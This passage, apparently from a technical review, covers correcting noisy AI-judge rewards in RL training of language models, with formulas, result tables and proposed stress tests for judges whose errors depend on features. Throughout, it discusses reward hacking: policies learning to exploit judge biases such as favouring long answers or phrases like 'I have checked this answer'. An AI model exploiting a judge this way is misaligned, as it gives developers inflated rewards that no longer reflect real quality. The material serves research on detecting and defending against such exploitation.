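Crayton tried a separate Rogan–Gladen correction for each of two prompts, one neutral and one that confidently asserted that an invented thing existed. Each correction used 48 labelled responses. Correction reduced the automatic scorer's estimate of the difference in unsupported claims between the prompts from 11.3 points to 3.2. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the corrected estimate didn't show which prompt produced more unsupported claims. Labelling all 600 responses in the 300 matched pairs gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval of 2.1 to 11.8.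 Crayton concluded that the correction was too uncertain to replace direct labelling.

### From scores to rewards

In reinforcement learning, Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, used the same algebra to correct each reward. They adapted it from a method for training classifiers on mislabelled data. For a judge reward $r$ of 0 or 1, the corrected reward is

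$$\hat r=\frac{r-f}{J}.$$

With the uniform judge, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of (1 − 0.25)/0.65 = 1.15, and a rejected one gets −0.25/0.65 = −0.38. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.15 − 0.1 × 0.38 = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For rewards with several levels, the method inverts the matrix of error probabilities, as Barron's method does.

On five Atari games, the correction raised PPO's average score by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. However, it also makes the rewards noisier. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows by at most a factor of $1/J^2$, which is 4 when $J$ is 0.5 and 25 when $J$ is 0.2.

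They estimated the error rates without trusted labels by combining repeated noisy rewards for the same situation and action to guess the true reward. This wouldn't work for a judge that makes the same mistake every time. If a judge always accepts answers containing "Certainly", its repeated rewards for such an answer would all match, so the estimated error rate would be close to zero.

Two groups brought the correction to language models in 2025. Cai, Wang and colleagues call it the backward correction and add a "forward" one (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, 2025). El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues adapt the backward correction to GRPO (*Noise-corrected GRPO*, 2025).

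Used alone, the backward correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO. Subtracting the group's mean removes $f$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of $1/J$. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. They calculate the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part due to judge errors:

$$Z=\operatorname{var}(\hat r)-\frac{\bar r\,s(1-s)+(1-\bar r)\,f(1-f)}{J^2},$$

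where $\bar r$ is the group's mean corrected reward. The square root of $Z$ replaces the usual standard deviation. This estimate is unreliable in small groups. If the uniform judge accepts one response in eight, $Z$ is about −0.19, which is impossible for a variance, so the algorithm has to substitute a small positive number.

In Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. This is equivalent to multiplying the weight of the KL penalty by $J$ and taking larger steps. The correction strengthens a weakened signal, but it can't change which responses in a group get a positive advantage.

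### Measured gains

El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped rewards at random on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 65.9% to 70.6%, compared with 74.3% without noise. Llama-3.2-1B scored higher with corrected noisy rewards (71.0%) than with clean ones (65.7%). They suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. But in these runs it only rescales the advantages, so the clean run might also have improved with a larger scale.

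They then used real reward models, turning their scores into yes-or-no rewards. The table shows accuracy after training with Dr. GRPO.

| Task | Policy | Reward model | Estimated $J$ | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Maths | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Maths | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
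| Maths | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Code | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Code | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

Every policy improved, but another result in the same study suggests that accuracy varies a lot between runs by chance. The researchers also tested the backward correction in ordinary GRPO without adjusting the standard deviation. According to their algebra, this should give exactly the same advantages as no correction, yet accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. The full correction raised accuracy by 2.7 and 2.8 points in the same two settings, so those gains could be partly or wholly due to chance.

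To estimate the error rates for maths, they set aside 1,494 examples and made half of the answers wrong by changing numbers. Their theory guarantees that the resulting estimate of $J$ is accurate to within 23.5% for one maths reward model and 18.4% for the other. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2% of the altered answers, but its false-positive rate could be higher on a policy's own mistakes, which may be more convincing than an answer with an altered number.

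The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $1-s$. One way to get its stated properties is to weight accepted responses by $1-s$ and rejected ones by $-s$, which gives +0.1 and −0.9 for the uniform judge. Right answers then average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.25 × 0.1 − 0.75 × 0.9 = −0.65, or $-J$. The expected update points in the right direction, and the correction never divides by $J$. This fits the report by Cai and colleagues that the forward version is more stable under heavy noise.

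They estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and 6 of 60 rechecked rejections turn out to be right. That implies about 60 of the 600 rejections are wrong. If every accepted answer is right, there are about 460 right answers in total, and the false-negative rate is 60/460, or 13%. That assumption suits rule-based checkers better than AI judges, whose wrong acceptances would be missed because only rejections are rechecked.

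According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker's false negatives depended on an answer's format. With real verifiers, the corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points compared with using the checker's uncorrected reward.

When a judge almost never rejects a right answer, the forward weights approach 0 for accepted responses and −1 for rejected ones, so the policy learns almost entirely from rejections. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives a similar idea from predictive values, treating rejected responses as reliable counterexamples and accepted ones as unlabelled. But reliable rejections can be rare. A language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems was nearly always right when it rejected an answer, but it rejected only 9–13% of the wrong ones.

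### One correction for every response

All of these training methods assume random errors, and El Mansouri and colleagues use a single pair of error rates for every prompt. A single pair can give wrong corrections for the length-biased judge, which has an overall false-positive rate of 0.257 and an overall $J$ of 0.643 when half the answers are short and half are long. The table compares a pooled correction based on these figures with separate corrections for each length. The last row uses the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, setting $\beta=0.05$.

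| Average reward | Truth | Uncorrected | Pooled correction | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Long answers | 0.45 | 0.625 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| All answers | 0.475 | 0.5625 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Long minus short | −0.05 | +0.125 | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| Share of long answers after training | 27% | 92% | 98% | 27% |

The pooled correction makes the overall average exactly right, so it would pass a check against the policy's true accuracy. But dividing by $J$ enlarges every reward difference between responses, including the unearned advantage of long answers, which grows from 0.125 to 0.19. As a result, the policy writes even more long answers.

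Correcting short and long answers separately recovers the true gap of −0.05. Short answers get 1.125 if accepted and −0.125 if rejected, and long answers get 1.2 and −0.8. Wrong answers then average 0 and right ones average 1, regardless of length. Unlike a fixed length penalty, this removes the length bonus on every prompt, easy or hard for the policy. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't cancel the correction, because it differs between the two lengths.

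The inverse method, which replaces each verdict with its predictive value, is better for estimating averages but worse here. Short answers would get 0.9 if accepted and 0.1 if rejected, and long answers would get 0.648 and 0.12. The overall gap is again −0.05, but a wrong long answer still averages 0.33 and a wrong short one 0.18, so half of the original length bonus remains on a prompt where every answer is wrong. This happens because the policy learns from comparisons within one prompt, while a predictive value averages over easy and hard prompts.

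There is little direct evidence on structured errors. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026) compared noise correction across several error patterns. Accuracy was 72.4% with symmetric errors, 71.6% when errors depended on confidence and 71.3% when two verifiers made correlated errors. A method that skipped uncertain updates scored 1.6 to 2.0 points higher in every case. None of these patterns was a trigger that the policy could learn to produce, and Gupta and Joshi found that nobody had tested the forward or backward correction against one. They also report that the forward correction failed on incorrect answer keys taken from a model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that such errors depend on the question.

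### Why separate rates are hard to use

Developers can correct only for features they have thought to measure. Measuring separate error rates for answers of different lengths does not correct a judge's bias toward confident answers. Adding features quickly becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups, most of which contain too few answers to measure an error rate.

Each group also needs enough labels. Measuring the false-positive rate for long answers to within 5 points takes about 370 labeled wrong long answers. Even then, the estimate might be 0.35 instead of 0.40. The corrected average for long answers would then be (0.625 − 0.35)/0.55 = 0.50, which would erase the true advantage of short answers. Wrong long answers would still get a bonus of 0.09.

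Dividing by $J$ makes the rewards noisiest for the groups where the judge is weakest. The gap between the corrected rewards for an accepted and a rejected response is $1/J$, so it is 2 when $J$ is 0.5 and 10 when $J$ is 0.1. Wang, Liu and Li suggest reducing this noise by mixing corrected and uncorrected rewards, but an equal mix would leave long answers with a false advantage of 0.04 in the example. If the judge accepts every answer containing "Certainly", $J$ is zero for those answers, and no correction can separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

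Finally, the rates change during training. Separate rates stay valid when the policy only writes more long answers, whereas the pooled false-positive rate rises. But the policy can also learn to write more convincing wrong answers of the same length, which raises the separate false-positive rates too. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it checked got stronger. If its sensitivity stayed at 0.9, a correction based on the specificity of 0.68 would later give wrong answers an average reward of (0.83 − 0.32)/0.58 = 0.88, compared with 1 for right answers. Egashira and colleagues tested near-miss rules whose false-positive rates also rose close to 1.

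Developers would therefore have to keep measuring the rates on the policy's latest responses. In the length example, estimating both false-positive rates to within 5 points takes about 950 trusted grades, so ten measurements would take about 9,500. Using a trusted verifier at every tenth step of a 500-step run with 256 responses per step takes 12,800 grades, about a third more. That schedule couldn't prevent the "python" collapse, but it doesn't require developers to know which feature the judge favours.

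## Testing a judge with structured errors instead of random noise

Developers can study a judge's errors before they train with it. They take a task with a trusted checker, corrupt some of the checker's verdicts on purpose, and observe the effect on the policy. Most of these tests flip verdicts at random. A more realistic test makes the errors depend on a feature of the response. Epidemiologists already have a procedure for choosing the error rates.

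### What a random-flip test holds fixed

If a policy trained on verdicts with random flips ends up close to one trained on clean verdicts, the policy can learn that task from a signal weakened by a factor of $J$.

In a test with random noise, the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is right. As Egashira and colleagues point out, its false positive and false negative rates therefore stay constant throughout training, whatever the policy learns to write. Most of these tests also draw new errors each time a question comes up, so no particular wrong answer earns a reward every time.

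A real judge's error rates change with the model it grades. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) uses 1,106 attempts at web-browsing tasks by four AI agents, each labelled by experts. One GPT-4o judge accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of the failed attempts, depending on which agent made them. Some of that spread may come from the labels, since two experts agreed on only 89.3% of the attempts they both graded. But a policy also changes during training, so a test that fixes the judge's error rate in advance leaves out variation that probably matters.

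Even with a real judge, reporting only how often it is right doesn't show how its particular errors affect training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) examines whether a rubric judge's agreement with a trusted judge predicts how well the trained policy performs, but it doesn't identify which errors cause which outcomes.

### Quantitative bias analysis

Epidemiologists often suspect that their measurements are wrong but have no validation data to correct them. They can use quantitative bias analysis to work out how much the errors could affect the results. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) describes the main versions. The researcher chooses bias parameters, such as a sensitivity and a specificity, which can't be estimated from the study's own data. A simple analysis uses one value for each parameter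 and gives one corrected result. A multidimensional analysis repeats this for many combinations of values, and a tipping-point analysis is used to find any combinations that would overturn the study's conclusion. A probabilistic analysis draws the values from distributions thousands of times. If the errors may be differential, the researcher uses separate values for each group.

The choice between equal and separate error rates can matter more than whether to correct at all. In *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes*, Ghoreishi, Kurth and colleagues (2026) studied 11,180 American adults. Of the self-described vegetarians, 68% told interviewers they had eaten meat, poultry or fish the day before. The researchers drew error rates from distributions, used them to reassign each person's likely diet, recalculated the odds ratio, and repeated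 this 100,000 times. The table shows their results for low bone density.

| Measure of diet | Odds ratio for vegetarians |
|---|---|
| Self-report, uncorrected | 1.11 |
| Food interviews (the reference) | 1.27 |
| Self-report, corrected with equal error rates | 2.16 |
| Self-report, corrected with separate error rates | 1.33 |

Assuming equal rates gave a worse estimate than making no correction. All these estimates are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.06 to 4.94 for the third and 0.45 to 3.54 for the fourth.

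*Estimating community-wide indirect effects of influenza vaccination* uses both a statistical comparison of two sites and a mathematical model to estimate how much vaccination reduced flu. The two estimates differed. In a search for a tipping point, they became similar only if hospitals tested about 15% to 23% fewer patients at the vaccination site than at the other one. Readers can decide whether a testing gap that large is plausible.

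The same search works for a judge. The length-biased judge accepts 50% of short answers and 62.5% of long ones, with a sensitivity of 0.9 for both. Suppose its developers don't know its false-positive rates. If the rate is 0.10 for short answers, a rate of 0.35 for long answers would mean that both kinds are equally good. If it is 0.20 for short answers, the rate for long answers would have to be 0.42. So a gap of 22 to 25 percentage points between the false-positive rates would be enough to explain the entire apparent lead of long answers.

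### Adding training to the analysis

A bias analysis treats the responses as fixed, but training shifts a policy's responses toward those the judge scores highly. Developers therefore need to simulate training as well. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the feature is the claim "I have checked this answer", which appears in 20% of the policy's wrong answers. A program can find most versions of it. A trusted grader collects 100 of the policy's wrong answers that make the claim and 100 that don't. The judge accepts 40 of the first group and 15 of the second, so its overall false-positive rate is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.20. The gap between the two groups' rates is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 37.

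The developers then move to a task with an automatic checker, because they need the true reward of every response. They program the checker to accept some wrong answers, and they control how strongly those errors depend on the claim with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$f_{\text{claim}}=0.2+0.8\lambda,\qquad f_{\text{no claim}}=0.2\,(1-\lambda).$$

| $\lambda$ | False-positive rate with the claim | Without the claim | Overall rate at the start | Overall rate if 80% of wrong answers make the claim |
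|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The first row is an ordinary random-flip test. Every row has the same error rate at the start. With these numbers, $\lambda$ is also the gap between the two groups' error rates, so the real judge's $\lambda$ is about 0.25, and plausibly anywhere from 0.13 to 0.37. If the claim makes up a different share of wrong answers on the new task, the developers have to recalculate the two rates to keep the overall rate at 0.20. The higher settings help find the point at which the true reward starts to suffer. The bias is probably tolerable if that happens only when $\lambda$ reaches 0.75, but the judge needs work if it happens at 0.25.

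The last column of the table is hard to interpret. Suppose the policy trained at $\lambda=0.5$ does badly, and by the end the overall false-positive rate has risen from 0.20 to 0.50. Random errors at a rate of 0.50 would also have slowed learning. A matched random run can separate the effect of the errors' structure from the effect of their higher rate. At every step, it accepts wrong answers at random, at the overall rate the structured run had reached by that step. Yue and Vance matched random rejections to their judges for a similar reason.

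Suppose the policy scores 85% with clean rewards, 83% with random errors at a constant rate of 0.20, 80% in the matched random run and 70% in the structured run. The initial error rate then accounts for 2 points of the loss, the rise in that rate for 3, and the errors' dependence on the claim for the remaining 10.

During each run, developers should record the true reward next to the judge reward, both of the judge's error rates for responses with and without the claim, and how often the policy makes the claim. They should also record results for each kind of question, since an average can hide failure on a whole category. Most of these measurements need no extra responses. Egashira and colleagues calculated true rewards and error rates from the 256 responses the policy already wrote at each step. They used each question only once so that memorized answers wouldn't distort the figures.

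This series contains only false positives. False negatives need a separate series because a policy can often learn to avoid them. If the feature belongs to the question, such as its subject, rather than to the response, the test should also give the same answer the same verdict each time it appears.

### How many labels each group needs

Before any of this, developers have to measure the judge's false-positive rates well enough to notice a gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between $f_1$ and $f_0$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

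$$n=7.85\times\frac{f_1(1-f_1)+f_0(1-f_0)}{(f_1-f_0)^2}$$

wrong responses. The table gives the numbers when the rate without the feature is 0.15.

| Rate with the feature | Gap | Wrong responses per group, one per question | Wrong responses per group, eight per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 25 points | 47 | about 220 |
| 0.30 | 15 points | 118 | about 560 |
| 0.25 | 10 points | 248 | about 1,170 |
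| 0.20 | 5 points | 903 | about 4,250 |

The last column accounts for the fact that verdicts on the same question tend to be wrong together. With the correlation of 0.53 that Xin found for rule-based checkers, developers who take eight responses per question need 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.7 times as many responses as they would if the errors were independent. Taking one response from each of many questions requires far fewer responses. Developers can also compare responses that have the feature with responses to the same question that lack it, because the errors they share partly cancel.

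These counts include only wrong responses, which can't be identified without grading. If half the responses are wrong, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 500 grades in each group. Developers should search for the claim first and then sample from each group, because a plain random sample would need about 2,500 grades to find 248 wrong responses that make the claim.

### Structured and uniform errors at the same rate

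*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares structured and random errors at the same rates, using simulated robots instead of language models. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher chooses between pairs of short clips of behaviour, a reward model learns from the choices, and the robot trains on that model's rewards. Li and colleagues reversed 10% to 40% of the choices, either uniformly at random or according to some feature of the pair. The table shows the final return for two of their three robots, averaged over five runs (higher is better).

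| Which choices they reversed | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 652 | 309 | 848 | 120 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 585 | 270 | 777 | 360 |
| Pairs that the reward model scored almost equally | 550 | 2 | 918 | 113 |
| Both criteria combined | 562 | 0 | 762 | 170 |
| Pairs that differed greatly in the force applied | 642 | 114 | 905 | 271 |

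Across the three robots and eight kinds of structure, structured errors led to a lower return than uniform errors in 20 of 24 comparisons at 10% noise and in 16 of 24 at 40%. Many of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs. On HalfCheetah, all eight kinds led to lower returns than uniform errors at both noise levels, but on Walker half of them led to higher returns.

Errors made by real models can also do less harm than random ones. When a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters chose between images of a cart balancing a pole, it was wrong 45.8% of the time, yet the cart reached a return of −201. With uniform errors at the same rate, the return was −2,237. The model's mistakes were mostly on nearly identical images, where a wrong choice barely distorts the reward model. The advantage disappeared with two larger and more accurate models, although Li and colleagues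 had the resources for only one run with each.

The main results concern RIME, a training method that filters out suspicious labels and was designed for uniform noise. In 94% of the HalfCheetah settings, at least one of three methods without explicit filtering outperformed RIME. A defence that works against random label flips may therefore fail against structured errors, so developers should test against both.

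These experiments provide less evidence about exploitation because most of the errors depended on how hard two clips were to tell apart. Unlike a phrase that a language model can adopt, that difficulty isn't a habit a robot can adopt to earn more reward.

### Structured errors that did little harm

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang studied weak unit tests, whose errors are structured because the tests accept the same wrong program every time. Each of the 250 Python tasks had about three original tests and about a hundred extra ones. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with each set, using five seeds and 400 steps for each, and fixed the analysis in advance.

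The original tests inflated the training reward, but the policy trained with the extra tests finished only 0.20 points ahead on new tasks (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). Zhang had decided to treat a loss of up to 1.5 points as harmless. False positives did not become more common, even in 800-step runs with two other model families.

One likely reason is that these errors, like wrongly rewarded trivia answers, have nothing in common that the policy could carry to another task. On 9 of 11 tasks with persistent errors, the share of falsely accepted programs that produced the typical wrong output was at least as high for the untrained models as for the trained ones. However, in about 12% of the groups where any program passed the original weak tests, they rewarded only wrong programs, since every program that passed them failed the extra tests.

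The average could still hide some damage. On new tasks whose original tests were weak, the policy trained with original tests scored 1.6 points lower than the other policy. But in a second model family it scored 1.4 points higher, so the evidence is unclear. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a worse outcome. When its developers added coding problems with weak tests to their training data, test-set accuracy suddenly dropped midway through training. Zhang changed only the tests, but these developers added unfiltered problems as well as errors, so their experiment can't show that the weak tests alone caused the drop.

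### What the review recommends

These results fit Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the structure of an error determines what kind of outcome to expect, while its rate determines how much harm it does within that kind. They group Zhang's weak tests with other errors that a policy can't learn to trigger, whose effects are gradual or bounded. The error rate is still of some use in predicting the outcome. In one study they cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was at the start, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

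Gupta and Joshi's evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, most of the tasks are mathematical, and several central results rest on a single run. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training. The studies also differ so much in models and budgets that Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of effects, not their size.

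They therefore propose a reporting protocol. Researchers should report the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and describe how the errors are structured. They should also report a trusted reward alongside the training reward, the best checkpoint as well as the last, the variation between seeds, and results for each category. Experiments should cover more than one model family, use benchmarks newer than the model, and include control runs with random rewards or rewards for format alone. A table of error rates with and without each suspected feature would show the structure of the errors, and other researchers could use those rates in their own stress tests.

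### What the tests cost

One training run by Plesner and colleagues took about 64 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The full design for a single feature might have nine settings: clean rewards, coin-toss rewards, four values of $\lambda$, and a matched random run for each of the three values above zero. With five seeds per setting, that is 45 runs and 2,880 GPU-hours, or 5,760 GPU-hours with a second model family. Even five seeds may not be enough to detect subtle effects. Zhang's confidence intervals were ±0.6 to 0.8 points, so that study could not reliably detect a loss of less than about 1.5 points.

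A smaller plan starts with clean rewards, $\lambda=0$, $\lambda=1$ and one matched random run, which together take 1,280 GPU-hours. If full dependence does no harm, developers can probably postpone testing the milder settings. Developers can use even less compute by applying different error patterns to a stored batch of responses and comparing the resulting updates, as Wilson and colleagues did. This requires no training run, but it can't show a feature spreading.

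Zhang's audit also takes little compute. It sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the task's share of false rewards during training. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of all the false rewards. However, the audit did not predict whether the false rewards would do damage.

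### Features nobody thought to include

A stress test covers only the features its designers chose, and epidemiologists have the same problem when they test for biases. In *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers who leave their assumptions unstated test a selective set of biases and reach misleading conclusions. They recommend describing an ideal study, listing every assumption needed to treat the real study as equivalent, and drawing a diagram of how each assumption could fail. Their simulations also support analysing several biases together instead of one at a time. For a judge, this would mean varying length and headings in the same runs, because long answers often have more headings and the judge's errors on the two features may add up or cancel.

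Language models can help extend the list. *BiasScope* (2026) uses them to search for unknown biases in judges, and found some across several model families and sizes. A newly found bias matters for training only if the policy writes the feature that triggers it often enough. The exposure audit in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* measures how often the policy does so.

Developers can also check whether their list of features is missing anything. On a task with a trusted checker, they train one policy with the real judge and another with simulated errors that match every error rate they have measured. If the policy trained with simulated errors reaches a true reward of 70% and the one trained with the real judge reaches only 62%, the measured features don't explain the 8-point gap. An unlisted feature may be responsible, or the judge's error rates may have changed as the policy learned more convincing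 mistakes. Developers can then read the answers that the judge accepted and the checker rejected.

Even this check needs a task with definite answers. A judge that overrates flattery in medical advice may show no sign of it on arithmetic, where the policy has few chances to flatter. For open-ended work, the comparison depends on the accuracy of the trusted grades, and people would have to supply many of them.
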